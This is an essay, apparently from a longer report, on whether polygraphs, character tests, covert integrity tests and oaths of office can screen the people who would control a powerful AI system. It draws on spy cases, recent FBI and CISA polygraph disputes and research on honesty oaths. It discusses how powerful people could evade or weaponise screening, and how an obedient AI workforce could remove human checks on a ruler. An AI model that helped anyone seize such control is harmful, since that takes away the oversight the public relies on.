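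The CIA's inspector general criticised the polygraph unit for passing Ames despite some indications of deception, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). The polygraph may therefore have recorded signs of deception, and the examiners may have disregarded them. The inspector general also faulted the security office for not following up information about Ames's spending in 1990.

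*An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), by the staff of the Senate intelligence committee, also found serious flaws in the CIA's polygraph procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), and criticised the joint CIA and FBI investigation begun in 1991. Ames topped a list of 29 employees under scrutiny, but investigators did not ask for his financial records for ten months. Those records could have contradicted his story about his wife's family even if he stayed calm under questioning.

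Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior Cuba analyst, spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years at the agency. *Source* (Maschke, 2001), a post on a website that campaigns against polygraphs, cites a report that she passed at least one polygraph. She had reportedly been trained in countermeasures in Cuba before she joined the agency. If so, her case resembles the experiments with coached volunteers, although nobody can be sure that the training is why she passed.

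The Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) examined how the agency had tried to deter and detect her spying. The House intelligence committee's chairman had requested the review, and the committee had asked for recommendations to fix weaknesses in the agency's security and counterespionage procedures. The department's managers agreed with all of the inspector general's recommendations.

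The cases of Ames and Montes show that a spy can pass a polygraph, but not how often spies do. We know about them because investigators caught them by other means. The record doesn't include anyone whom the polygraph deterred from spying, or any spy who hasn't been caught.

### People who believe their own account

A lie detector can only catch people saying what they do not believe, so people who have convinced themselves of a false account can pass without using any countermeasure.

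Suppose an executive hides a failed safety test from the board because the news would delay a product. In the first week he knows why he did it, and a lie detector test might catch him. Over the next year he tells colleagues many times that the result was preliminary and would only have confused the directors, until he believes it. If an examiner then asks whether he has ever hidden a safety problem from the board, he will say no and believe he is telling the truth.

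Some volunteers in the 2001 experiment tried something similar, telling themselves that they had not really stolen the dollar because the researchers had told them to take it. As a group, the guilty people who used countermeasures gained nothing from them. But these volunteers had only just thought of the excuse and still knew that the examiner would call it theft, so the experiment is poor evidence about someone who has believed a flattering story for years.

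The broad questions used in screening make self-deception easier, because it is often unclear what counts as a violation. People who always give themselves the benefit of the doubt will quickly decide they have done nothing wrong and could pass, while a scrupulous colleague may worry about a trivial lapse, react strongly and be flagged.

In the example, an investigator could still find the safety report and the emails about it, but there may be no such record of a person's motives. Someone who is sure that only they can be trusted with a powerful AI system might describe taking control of it as protecting the public, and sincerely deny wanting power.

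### Who controls the test

A person with authority over the examiners has easier ways to evade or corrupt screening at every stage than Ames and Montes had, because they had to get past examiners they did not control.

Whoever chooses the examiner can influence the verdict without asking for a particular one. In one experiment described by the National Research Council, examiners' expectations changed how they scored charts that had previously been inconclusive, but not charts with a clear result. A smaller study of 28 examinations found no effect of expectations. The choice of examiner may therefore matter most when the readings are ambiguous. An examiner may also hesitate to fail someone who can end their career.

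The people who write the questions for a polygraph test decide what it covers. *Trump & Co's Polygraph Pandemonium* (2025), an opinion piece, describes a Reagan-era Defense Department training manual that included intrusive questions. The department abolished the manual after the press revealed what examiners were asking.

The pass mark can also be manipulated, because polygraph results often include an inconclusive category. The FBI does not clear people whose results are inconclusive, though it lets them retake the test the next day. HSToday reported that the Justice Department's inspector general checked 12 cases in which an applicant's results remained unresolved, and found that the FBI had followed its policy and rejected every applicant. An organisation that wanted to favour someone could count an inconclusive result as a pass, or let them retake the test until they passed.

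Screening works only if somebody acts on the result. In 2014 an inspector general reviewed the files of nearly 300 employees of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The office had failed to report possible crimes that came up in at least 3 percent of the cases, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2014). The inspector general blamed the lack of a clear reporting policy, which could be mere disorganisation, but the same gap would let an agency hide an admission by someone important.

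Finally, somebody may be able to waive the test altogether.

### Waivers at the FBI

In November 2025 ProPublica reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had exempted three senior staff from having to pass a polygraph: his personal assistant, the bureau's liaison with Congress and his deputy, Dan Bongino (*FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff*, Defense One, 2025). ProPublica relied on a former senior FBI official and several other government officials, who spoke anonymously.

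According to those sources, the liaison and the assistant had taken the test but not cleared it. ProPublica could not establish whether Bongino had taken one, and said he might have been exempted in advance. All three then got access to some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. Former officials could not recall a similar waiver for anyone so senior. One knew of a single waiver in seven years under the previous director, for an outside expert with inconclusive results.

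The FBI denied that any of the three had failed a polygraph and said it followed all laws and procedures on personnel security. Its spokesman initially said they did not have to take one because they were political appointees, but four lawyers told ProPublica that such appointees get no automatic exemption. Bongino called the report a "complete fabrication" and said he had met the background requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*. He did not give the polygraph as a reason when he announced in December that he would leave the bureau in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI No. 2 Official Bongino to Exit Post After Rocky Tenure* (2025).

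The FBI's denial and ProPublica's account of the two staff members could both be literally true, because a person whose result is inconclusive has not failed but has not met the bureau's standard either. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell what happened. Senator Dick Durbin had asked Patel about the matter at a hearing in September. Patel would not say whether anyone on his senior team had received a disqualifying result, and when asked about waivers he replied, "I have to get back to you." A person familiar with the matter said the FBI did not answer the committee's later questions. An employee of the FBI's security division had also filed a formal complaint that the waivers broke its policy.

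Many honest people fail the polygraph, so a fair system needs a way to grant them waivers. The problem with the reported arrangement is that the person granting the waivers was also the recipients' boss and wanted them in their jobs.

### A failed test at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American government networks, power grids and other vital systems. In 2025 its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, asked to see highly sensitive intelligence. A senior official turned down his first request because Gottumukkala had no urgent need for the intelligence. The agency approved a second request on condition that he pass a polygraph, according to a letter from Democratic members of Congress Thompson, Himes and Swalwell (2025). He took the test in July and reportedly failed.

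The people who had arranged the polygraph faced the most immediate consequences. On August 1 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, suspended the security clearances of at least five career employees and a contractor. It accused staff of giving Gottumukkala false information about whether he had to take the test, and put them on leave. According to Fox News, the department said that he "did not fail a sanctioned polygraph", that nobody had authorised the test, and that the discipline followed its policy.

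A failed polygraph of this kind normally leads to a security review. In March 2026 members of Congress asked for an investigation, saying it was unclear whether CISA's security chief had notified the Director of National Intelligence and started that review (Nextgov, *Lawmakers seek watchdog probe into former acting CISA chief’s polygraph failures*, 2026). By then DHS had moved Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, to another job in the department (Axios, *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*, 2026). The same month, DHS closed its inquiry into the staff and cleared them, an official told Nextgov (*DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief’s failed polygraph exam*, 2026).

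Gottumukkala may well have been honest and the polygraph wrong. The department's version could also be partly right, since staff might have misunderstood the rules. Even so, people who had helped to test their boss spent more than seven months under suspicion before DHS cleared them. Others asked to arrange a test for a powerful person are likely to remember that, even if nobody meant it as a warning.

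### Leak hunts and loyalty tests

In 2025, the polygraph became a common tool for finding leakers. The FBI confirmed in April that it was testing employees who might have talked to the press, and DHS and the Defense Department were doing the same, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). In October, leaked documents described a plan for random polygraphs of scores of people at the Pentagon's headquarters, including many top officials. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), the concern was leaks of sensitive, but not necessarily classified, information.

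Officials defended these inquiries as a way to protect security and stop sabotage from within. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said her department had identified two people who leaked information about its operations. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, accused leakers of spreading false information to undercut the president's agenda, according to SpaceWar. But Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, called the tests more theatre than fact in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) and warned that they can appear to convey certainty.

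Governments have good reason to look for people who leak secrets. Asking employees whether they have leaked classified information is a fair test of integrity, because they promised to protect it. But former FBI employees told ProPublica that polygraph examiners had also asked senior staff whether they had said anything negative about Director Patel, which is a question about loyalty to one person. A former agent objected that FBI employees owe their loyalty to the Constitution, not to the director, according to Tickle the Wire's *FBI Under Patel Uses Polygraphs to Root Out Critics*. The FBI declined to comment, calling it a personnel matter.

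A loyalty test can look like an integrity test to outsiders because it uses the same machine, examiners and kind of report. An employee who criticised the director can admit it and risk their career, or deny it and risk failing. If they deny it and fail, their superiors can say they lied to an examiner, which sounds like a failure of integrity, and few people who hear about it will ask what the question was. Agencies have also long sought loyalty through oaths, but an oath of office normally commits the official to a constitution or a set of duties.

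A loyalty test for the staff of an AI project could make everyone less safe. Suppose the project's leader has government authority to polygraph staff, and the examiners ask them whether they have discussed the project with legislators or criticised its leadership. Those who fail will include many of the people most likely to resist or report an abuse of power. If they lose their access, the leader could then truthfully announce that everyone with access had passed a polygraph.

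### Tests as weapons against opponents

Someone who wants to discredit opponents can use a test that often makes mistakes. In the National Research Council's example, the "suspicious" setting wrongly fails 16 percent of honest people. If a leader orders tests for 20 honest critics at this setting, about three will fail on average, and the chance that at least one fails is 97 percent (1 minus 0.84 to the twentieth power, if the results are independent). The leader can then publicise the failures and leave out the other results.

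The leader can use repeated tests in the same way, by requiring critics to pass several in a row and letting allies keep trying until they pass one. Each test could follow the normal procedure with an honest examiner, because the leader needs only to decide who takes the test, how often, and which results count.

Prejudice can have similar effects without a political motive. In the 1990s, colleagues of David Tenenbaum, an engineer working for the US Army, suspected him of spying for Israel. Investigators alleged that he had admitted during a polygraph to disclosing classified information, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Case of Mr. David Tenenbaum* (2008). The FBI investigated, but no charges followed. The inspector general concluded that investigators had targeted him because of his religion and ethnicity, as the watchdog group POGO recounts. Unless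 the whole polygraph session is recorded, anyone reviewing an alleged admission must rely largely on the examiner's account of what the person said.

Personality tests are open to the same abuse. Someone accused of a specific act can produce evidence against the accusation, but a verdict that they are a liar or a psychopath is much harder to disprove.

### Independent examiners and published rules

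Screening is weakest against people who already have power over the screeners. The same test can keep an ordinary applicant out of the FBI while the director's chosen staff get in without passing it. Even a perfect lie detector would not solve this, because a director could waive the test.

A defender of screening can reply that these are failures of administration, many of which better rules would prevent. The examiners could work for an outside body, so the person being tested could not hire, promote or dismiss them. That body could set the questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts before it knew who would be tested. It could record every session and send the results to more than one authority. Waivers could require written reasons from someone who had no part in choosing the candidate.

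This is a good reply, and publishing the rules would probably do little harm, even if dishonest candidates used them to prepare. In Honts and Alloway's experiment, guilty people who had a book about the test for a week were no more likely to pass. Coaching does seem to help, but a candidate who can afford a coach can probably learn the procedure anyway.

Outside inspectors have also found faults. They discovered the unreported crimes at the satellite agency, and the Justice Department's inspector general made eight recommendations on how the FBI should handle unresolved results. But such reviews usually come after the event. The one at the satellite agency appeared in 2014 and covered tests from 2009 to 2012. Inspectors may also lack independence. POGO complained that a lawyer who had played a role in the Tenenbaum affair later worked on it for an inspector general without disclosing that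 role.

Rules already existed in both of the American cases from 2025. The FBI's published guidelines require a polygraph for employment, and intelligence procedures call for a security review after a failed test like the one at CISA. These rules gave an FBI employee grounds to complain and members of Congress something specific to ask about, but they did not ensure that anyone got an answer.

Only someone whom the controller cannot punish or replace can enforce such rules. A company's board might do it, but most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats within days of dismissing Sam Altman. A head of state may have no superior, and may appoint the officials who oversee the examiners. Independent screening is therefore most realistic before an appointment, while candidates have no authority over their examiners. After the appointment, a second test depends partly on the officeholder's willingness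 to take it.

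## Can character be measured instead of lies?

A lie detector cannot catch people who believe their own account, or who have not yet thought of abusing power. A measure of character might catch them, because a disposition to exploit others would exist before any plan to do so. Tests of honesty predict ordinary misconduct at work, though researchers disagree about how well. A clever candidate can fake many of these tests, and nobody has been able to check whether any of them predicts how a person would use great power.

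### The argument for screening leaders

Althaus and Baumann begin their case with Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who they think had similar personalities. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler ordered the filming of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched the film again and again.

Psychologists describe such people using four traits called the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends and care little about morality. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy making others suffer. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. Mild versions are common, since many people flatter their bosses or enjoy seeing a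 politician they dislike embarrassed, so the proposal targets only people with extreme scores.

The traits seem fairly stable over a person's life and have no established treatment, so a test taken before an appointment could in principle help predict how the person will behave years later. Althaus and Baumann also cite research suggesting that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, perhaps because they want power more and pursue it more ruthlessly. They expect a malevolent person in charge of an advanced AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. They would also screen the people whose feedback developers use to train such a system.

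Critics might reply that extremist ideologies and political chaos cause atrocities, whoever is in charge. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This suggests that a leader's character matters, although the three men also ruled in different circumstances. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in those who did good.

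People often misjudge dictators when they meet them. Churchill once said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also said he thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Either man may have said this for diplomatic reasons, but many intellectuals with no such motive praised dictators too.

Others did see the danger, but without objective evidence their warnings were easy to dismiss as slander. If everyone trusted a test of malevolence, a bad result would give a candidate's opponents and wavering supporters shared evidence they could act on together, rather than private suspicions. But the candidate's own followers would have to believe the result, and followers of a popular leader would probably attack the test instead.

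### How the traits might be measured

Most existing measures are questionnaires or interviews, which Althaus and Baumann consider easy to fool. The Psychopathy Checklist, one of the most common measures of psychopathy, also mixes different kinds of traits in one score. Its 20 items include both cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. A cruel and manipulative person with good self-control therefore scores lower than one who is also impulsive, but is probably more dangerous because they can plan and hide their intentions. Much of the research on psychopaths was also done in prisons, on people who had been caught.

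Reports from associates are harder to fake than the candidate's own answers, even though the candidate may have charmed or bribed the associates. In a later online forum discussion, one participant said that people with these traits are often found out before long and have to keep changing social circles. If so, former colleagues from several workplaces could expose at least the careless ones. Another participant partly agreed, but warned that colleagues would not be frank about someone powerful enough to identify critics and retaliate. Such reports are therefore more useful early in a candidate's career than once the candidate runs the company.

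Psychologists have also tried giving people tasks without revealing which trait the tasks measure. Althaus and Baumann looked briefly at this research and found that the few such tests seem to have low validity, meaning they measure the intended trait poorly.

Brain scans and other physiological measures might be the hardest to fake. A scan could look for signs of pleasure, or an absence of distress, while someone watches a person in pain. Forum participants also suggested measuring how much someone's pupils widen, or how strongly the person startles, at disturbing images. These ideas need a lot more research. A surgeon might show little distress at a picture of an injury just because they are used to seeing injuries. Researchers would also need known cases to develop the test. The obvious ones are diagnosed psychopaths, who may differ from psychopaths clever enough to avoid a diagnosis.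 Many people would also object to rejecting someone for an inborn trait or a brain scan rather than for anything they had done.

### What workplace integrity tests predict

Employers already use written honesty tests, called integrity tests, and researchers have compared the scores with how people later behave. Overt tests contain direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty, and sometimes about past thefts. Personality-based tests measure traits such as reliability as indicators of honesty, so their purpose is less obvious.

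Researchers use a correlation to measure how well a test predicts an outcome, where 0 means the score is no help in predicting it and 1 means perfect prediction. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of .41, someone in the top half on the test has about a 63 percent chance of being in the top half at work. With a correlation of .15, the chance is about 55 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

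Two large reviews of integrity tests reached very different conclusions. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), published the next year as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), combined 665 results from more than 180 studies and other sources. Its best estimate of the correlation between job applicants' test scores and supervisors' later ratings was .41. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) used 104 studies that met stricter standards and found much weaker correlations.

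| What the test predicts | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | .34 | .15 |
| Misconduct, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct that people admitted | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct that others reported or recorded | .32 | .11 (reports), .15 (records) |

Both reviews found higher correlations when people reported their own misconduct. This may exaggerate how well the tests work, because someone willing to admit dishonest attitudes on a test is probably also willing to admit stealing in a survey. Records may understate it, because they leave out everyone who was not caught. When Ones and colleagues considered only studies that tested applicants and later checked for misconduct by other means, they estimated correlations of .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the estimate for overt tests was only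 .13.

Commercial interests may explain part of the gap between the reviews. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation with job performance of .27 in studies by companies that publish integrity tests and .12 in studies by others. The earlier review used a lot of unpublished data from those companies. It found almost no difference between published and unpublished results, but this does not rule out commercial bias, because a company can publish its own favourable study.

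The reviewers also disagreed about which studies to count. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied to critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 percent of the earlier review's studies they could obtain met their standards. Some types of study they excluded, including those that used polygraph results, gave correlations as high as .80. A high correlation with polygraph results shows that the two tests agree, but not that either predicts misconduct. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the newer review covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests.

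Statistical corrections also differed. If a company hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores vary little, and the correlation among them looks weaker than it would among all applicants. The earlier review corrected for this. But when Van Iddekinge and colleagues tried a similar correction, the correlation they found between scores and job performance rose only from .15 to .18.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the results from similar kinds of study in both reviews. They concluded that the choice of studies, the corrections and chance were each unlikely to explain the difference. They could not find the cause because neither review had documented all the results it used.

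*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later summary of hiring methods, puts the correlation between integrity tests and job performance at .31, the average of the two reviews' figures. It also estimates that the correlation varies widely between settings and would be below .05 in about one in ten, so an employer cannot assume that a test that worked elsewhere will work for its own staff.

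### Is a noisy test better than none?

About four years after Althaus and Baumann's essay, another writer on the online forum argued that noisy and imperfect screening for malevolence is probably better than none. The writer suggested screening politicians and AI laboratory staff, using the results either as one piece of information among many or with a cutoff score that disqualified people. Organisations could try it first where mistakes would do little harm. The writer said the post was intended to argue for screening, not to give a balanced assessment.

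Ones and colleagues made a similar argument about integrity tests. Critics complain that the tests reject many honest people, but an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject most of them anyway. As long as the test has some validity, the employer would reject even more honest people without it.

Even a weak test can help a company choose among the ten candidates. Suppose trustworthiness follows a bell curve and the bottom fifth of people are untrustworthy. If the company picks at random, it has a 20 percent chance of choosing an untrustworthy person. If it picks the candidate with the best test score, the chance falls to about 14 percent when the correlation is .15 and about 6 percent when it is .39. The benefit is smaller if the company needs most of the candidates. If it rejects only the lowest-scoring fifth, about 18 percent of the rest are untrustworthy with the weaker test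 and 16 percent with the stronger one.

These calculations rely on correlations measured in ordinary workers. The forum writer's argument works for a test that makes random mistakes, but faking is not random. If the most dangerous candidates are also the best at faking, they will be near the top of the list, where the company looks for its controller. In the example, if faking changed the correlation to −.1, picking the top scorer would raise the risk from 20 to about 25 percent. A noisy test is better than none only if dangerous people still score worse on it than others.

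A test that nobody could fake would solve this problem, but a commenter whose doctoral research was on reducing faking doubted that one was within reach. He had once hoped that better behavioural experiments and analysis of people's writing would help substantially, but had become much more pessimistic. In his experience, measures that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so questionnaires tend to predict an individual's behaviour better even though people can fake them. Getting a clearer signal might require something very intrusive, such as collecting everything a person has written online without their permission. He also disputed that researchers had neglected the problem, since psychologists have long worked on questionnaires that are harder to fake.

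Another participant replied that tests for a handful of very powerful positions could be expensive and need not work on a large scale, which is a reasonable answer to the objection about cost. The participant also suggested combining several tests to deal with noise. As with repeated polygraphs, that helps much less if the tests make the same mistakes, and the participant did not know whether researchers could find tests that make different ones.

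Ones and colleagues were more optimistic about faking. Applicants have an obvious reason to make themselves look honest, yet the tests still predicted their behaviour, so faking had not made the scores worthless. This is good evidence about the average applicant for an ordinary job, but it does not rule out that a few very skilled fakers do well on the test, because a few people hardly affect a correlation across thousands.

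AI might improve these tests, for example by scoring essays or recorded interviews. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues did not yet have enough evidence to compare such methods with older ones. They found that methods closely related to a particular job, such as asking candidates to do a sample of the work, usually predict performance better than general measures of personality. This suggests testing honesty by watching how people behave when they have a chance to be dishonest.

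### Covert integrity tests in police forces

Some police forces do this with covert integrity tests, which share only a name with the written tests. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a guide from a Geneva centre that works on police reform, describes them as simulated events in which an unsuspecting officer gets a chance to act unethically while others monitor. For example, an undercover investigator might hand in a lost wallet full of cash and see whether the officer records all the money. The scenario should give the officer a clear choice between passing and failing, according to a description quoted by the Parliament of Australia.

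The tests can screen for faults besides dishonesty. City Journal's *Good Cops* describes how New York's police department used them to find officers who lose their temper easily.

Investigators use targeted tests on officers they already suspect, while a random test could involve any officer. Random tests are partly a deterrent. CSVR (2003), a South African research centre, explains that officers may come to think any encounter with the public could be a test. Honest behaviour is then the safer choice, even for a corrupt officer.

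Covert tests catch people. In one set of tests described by U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, failures led to 51 criminal charges, just over half of them against police officers and the rest against other staff and civilians. Romania's anti-corruption directorate began using random and targeted tests after gaining permission in 2007, and it consults a prosecutor when someone fails. U4 found evidence that the tests also deter corruption and encourage officials to report bribes. It considers targeted tests more effective than random ones, partly because investigators can design them around the suspected misconduct.

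These results do not show how many corrupt officers pass. A high failure rate in targeted tests may mostly mean that investigators chose the right suspects. The tests also raise legal and ethical objections, since investigators might tempt someone into a crime that person would not otherwise have committed. *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* found that three of the country's eight police agencies ran targeted tests, but that such concerns had kept all of them from introducing random tests, except for drugs and alcohol.

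Still, covert tests have a big advantage over questionnaires, because knowing what honest behaviour looks like is not enough to pass. An officer has to behave honestly, at least whenever they think someone may be watching.

### Testing a few exceptional leaders

No one has yet controlled a decisive technology, so the evidence on tests of character has to come from ordinary jobs. Most of the results Ones and colleagues collected came from service industries, especially shops. Few were about highly complex jobs, although the tests seemed to work at least as well there. Only 11 results, covering 754 people, measured job performance in these jobs, with a correlation of .46. That is a reason not to dismiss the tests for skilled staff, but stealing from a shop or missing work is very different from seizing power over a country.

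Integrity tests may also measure the wrong thing. Ones and colleagues suspected that the tests mostly measure conscientiousness, meaning how dependable, careful and responsible someone is. That would explain why they predict absenteeism and rule-breaking in general better than theft alone. But a person who wants absolute power can be conscientious for decades, and might do very well on an integrity test without faking any answers. Althaus and Baumann consider this kind of strategic, self-controlled person the most dangerous.

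Researchers could instead score historical leaders on the four traits, using biographies and letters. But they would already know what each leader had done, and could easily find the traits they expected. To reduce this bias, they could use only evidence from before the leader took power and hide the leader's identity from the scorers. Even then, the behavior of leaders who had ordinary armies and officials might not show how leaders with obedient AI would behave.

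Covert tests would be hard to use on a chief executive. The board would have to run them without help from the executive's staff, and an executive who found out could claim the directors were plotting against him. A careful person might also turn down every small temptation while waiting for a large one. Deterrence depends on the fear of being caught and punished, and someone about to gain permanent control would have little reason to fear either.

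A board could still use such tests for a narrower purpose, to check whether its chief executive tells it the truth. The directors could get the result of a safety test directly from the engineers and then ask the executive how the test went, much as investigators hear a suspect's account before revealing their evidence. They would not need to stage anything or measure the executive's personality, and they could repeat the check as long as they had their own sources of information.

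## Do oaths of office make people keep faith?

Employers use personality tests to predict how someone will behave in a job, but an oath of office is meant to change how they behave. In experiments, people who have just promised to be honest lie somewhat less, at least when little money is at stake. Nobody has shown that an oath restrains a person with great power. An oath sworn by that person's subordinates may restrain them more, provided the subordinates swear to uphold a set of rules rather than to obey the person.

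### Four ways an oath might work

The ancient Greeks believed that the gods punished anyone who swore falsely, according to *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024). Psychologists now think an oath can work through conscience, because most people cheat only as far as they can still see themselves as honest, and a promise makes it harder to find excuses. An oath would do little to restrain someone who feels no guilt, or who has come to believe that taking power is a duty.

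Reputation is another reason to keep an oath. Officials usually swear in front of witnesses, so those who break their oath risk losing the trust of voters, colleagues or investors. This risk matters only if people find out, and only while the official still needs their trust.

Some oaths also create legal liability. A witness who lies under oath in court can go to prison for perjury. Breaking a general promise to serve faithfully is rarely a crime in itself, so lawmakers have to attach a penalty, and somebody has to enforce it.

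An oath can also give subordinates a common standard for refusing orders. Suppose a president orders the army to close the legislature. An officer who thinks the order is illegal may still obey if he expects everyone else to, because refusing alone would end his career and change nothing. If all the officers have publicly sworn to uphold the same constitution, each has a reason to refuse and some reason to expect that others will too. The officers' oaths can have this effect even if the president was insincere when he took his own.

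A very powerful person can escape most of these pressures. A ruler who controls the news and no longer needs supporters has little reason to worry about reputation, and one who appoints the prosecutors and judges has little reason to worry about the law. The common standard lasts longer, because a ruler still needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. But if obedient AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, as Forethought fears, those refusals would no longer matter, and the only pressure left would be the ruler's conscience, which nobody else can check.

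### Lying about the roll of a die

Most experiments on oaths test conscience, because the participants are anonymous and face no punishment. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues used a two-player game. A computer rolls a die and shows the result only to one player, the sender, who then tells the other, the receiver, what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver picks a number, and the players get one pair of payments if it matches the roll and another if it doesn't. Only the sender knows the amounts.

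Each sender played four versions of the game. In the selfish version, a successful lie earned the sender 1 unit of money and cost the receiver 5. In another, both players gained 10 from a lie.

Before entering the laboratory, half the senders received a form headed "Solemn Oath", on which they could swear upon their honour to tell the truth throughout the experiment. The researchers told them they were free to refuse, but 115 of the 120 signed. The researchers also varied the instructions, so that some senders read a neutral description of the game and others read that sending a false result was lying.

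In 2016 the team repeated the experiment with new people, each of whom made only one decision, in either the selfish version or the one where both players gained.

| Experiment | Lies without an oath | Lies under oath |
|---|---|---|
| Four decisions each, neutral instructions | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| Four decisions each, lies called lies | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| One decision each, neutral instructions | 43.9% | 27.3% |
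| One decision each, lies called lies | 33.3% | 12.7% |

In the original experiment, when the instructions were neutral, the difference between senders with and without an oath was small enough to be chance. The oath worked better when the instructions called a lie a lie, with 32 of the 60 senders under oath telling the truth all four times, compared with 14 of 60 without an oath.

To see whether the people with neutral instructions had failed to notice that they were lying, Jacquemet and colleagues looked at how long they took to decide. The typical liar took 37 seconds under oath and 31 without one. The researchers concluded that these people probably did notice, and hesitated, but decided that the game allowed it.

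People in power can make the same excuse, and they often write their own instructions. An executive who has convinced himself that a failed safety test was only preliminary would feel little conflict with an oath of honesty, especially if everyone in the company calls the test preliminary.

*Truth-telling under Oath* was partly a response to proposals that senior executives should swear an oath. In a similar experiment with future managers, reported in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56 percent without an oath to 41 percent with one. Selfish lies fell by more than half. The evidence for the overall drop is weak, however, because if the oath did nothing, a drop that large would still happen by chance about 7 percent of the time.

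### A test of 21 oaths

Researchers have tried many oaths in many settings, so it is hard to tell why some worked and others did not. Janis Zickfeld and many colleagues therefore tested 21 oaths in the same game and published the results in Nature Human Behaviour as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024).

According to the preprint, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States took part online. They earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their earnings and paid 35 percent of the reported amount as a tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could keep more by reporting less, without being punished. The researchers knew what each person had earned, so they could calculate tax compliance, the share of income that people reported.

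Compliance averaged 82.3 percent without an oath and 86.2 percent with one. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically reliable improvement. These are some of the results:

| Oath | Average tax compliance | Share of people who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| A plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| A promise to report earnings from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
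| The plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| A promise sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| The plain promise, made to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The oaths that described the forbidden behaviour did best, while those about honour, character and trust did little. Most oaths of office are more like the latter. These results are only weak evidence about how to write an oath, because none of the 20 more elaborate oaths was reliably better than the plain promise once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Experts, including the researchers who had proposed the oaths, could not predict which would work best.

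The experiment also leaves open whether promising matters at all. The comparison group saw no message about honesty, so a simple reminder that misreporting was forbidden might have worked as well as an oath. Zickfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies in which oaths worked better than reminders, but they did not test this themselves.

Other research has also found small effects. An analysis of 124 earlier results put the average effect at 0.27 standard deviations, but correcting for unpublished failures cut that to as little as 0.14. The average in the test of 21 oaths was 0.09. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reported an average of 0.13 across a series of experiments in several countries, but in one of them people under oath were more dishonest, perhaps because some resented having to swear.

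### Seventeen pence and a few minutes

People in these experiments had little money to gain by lying. The average person in the tax game earned 49 pence, so hiding all of it would have saved them 17 pence. Even with the most effective oath, almost one person in five lied to save so little. Participants in *Truth-telling under Oath* left with an average of €11.70, including €5 for turning up.

It is unclear how people would respond to larger temptations. Some who would cheat for a few pence might never commit a serious crime, because they could not excuse it to themselves. Others may be honest about small sums because the money isn't worth lying for. A company choosing someone to control a powerful AI system would badly want to distinguish between these two kinds of people, but the experiments can't do that.

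The oaths also came shortly before the temptation, whereas an official might not face a serious temptation until years after swearing one. In the tax game, compliance was 87.4 percent among people who swore just before reporting their income and 85.0 percent among those who swore earlier, before the sorting task, which took two minutes at most. The difference is small, and Zickfeld and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how long an oath's effects last.

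Suppose, generously, that an oath reduced abuses of power by the same proportion as it reduced lying in the tax game. About 25 percent of the people under oath lied, compared with 31 percent of the others, a reduction of about a fifth. If each of our ten candidates had a 20 percent chance of abusing power, an oath would lower that to about 16 percent. The chance that at least one would abuse power would fall from 89 to 82 percent, or to about 72 percent with the most effective oath. An oath costs almost nothing, so even a small reduction would be worth having, but it wouldn't justify relaxing any other precaution.

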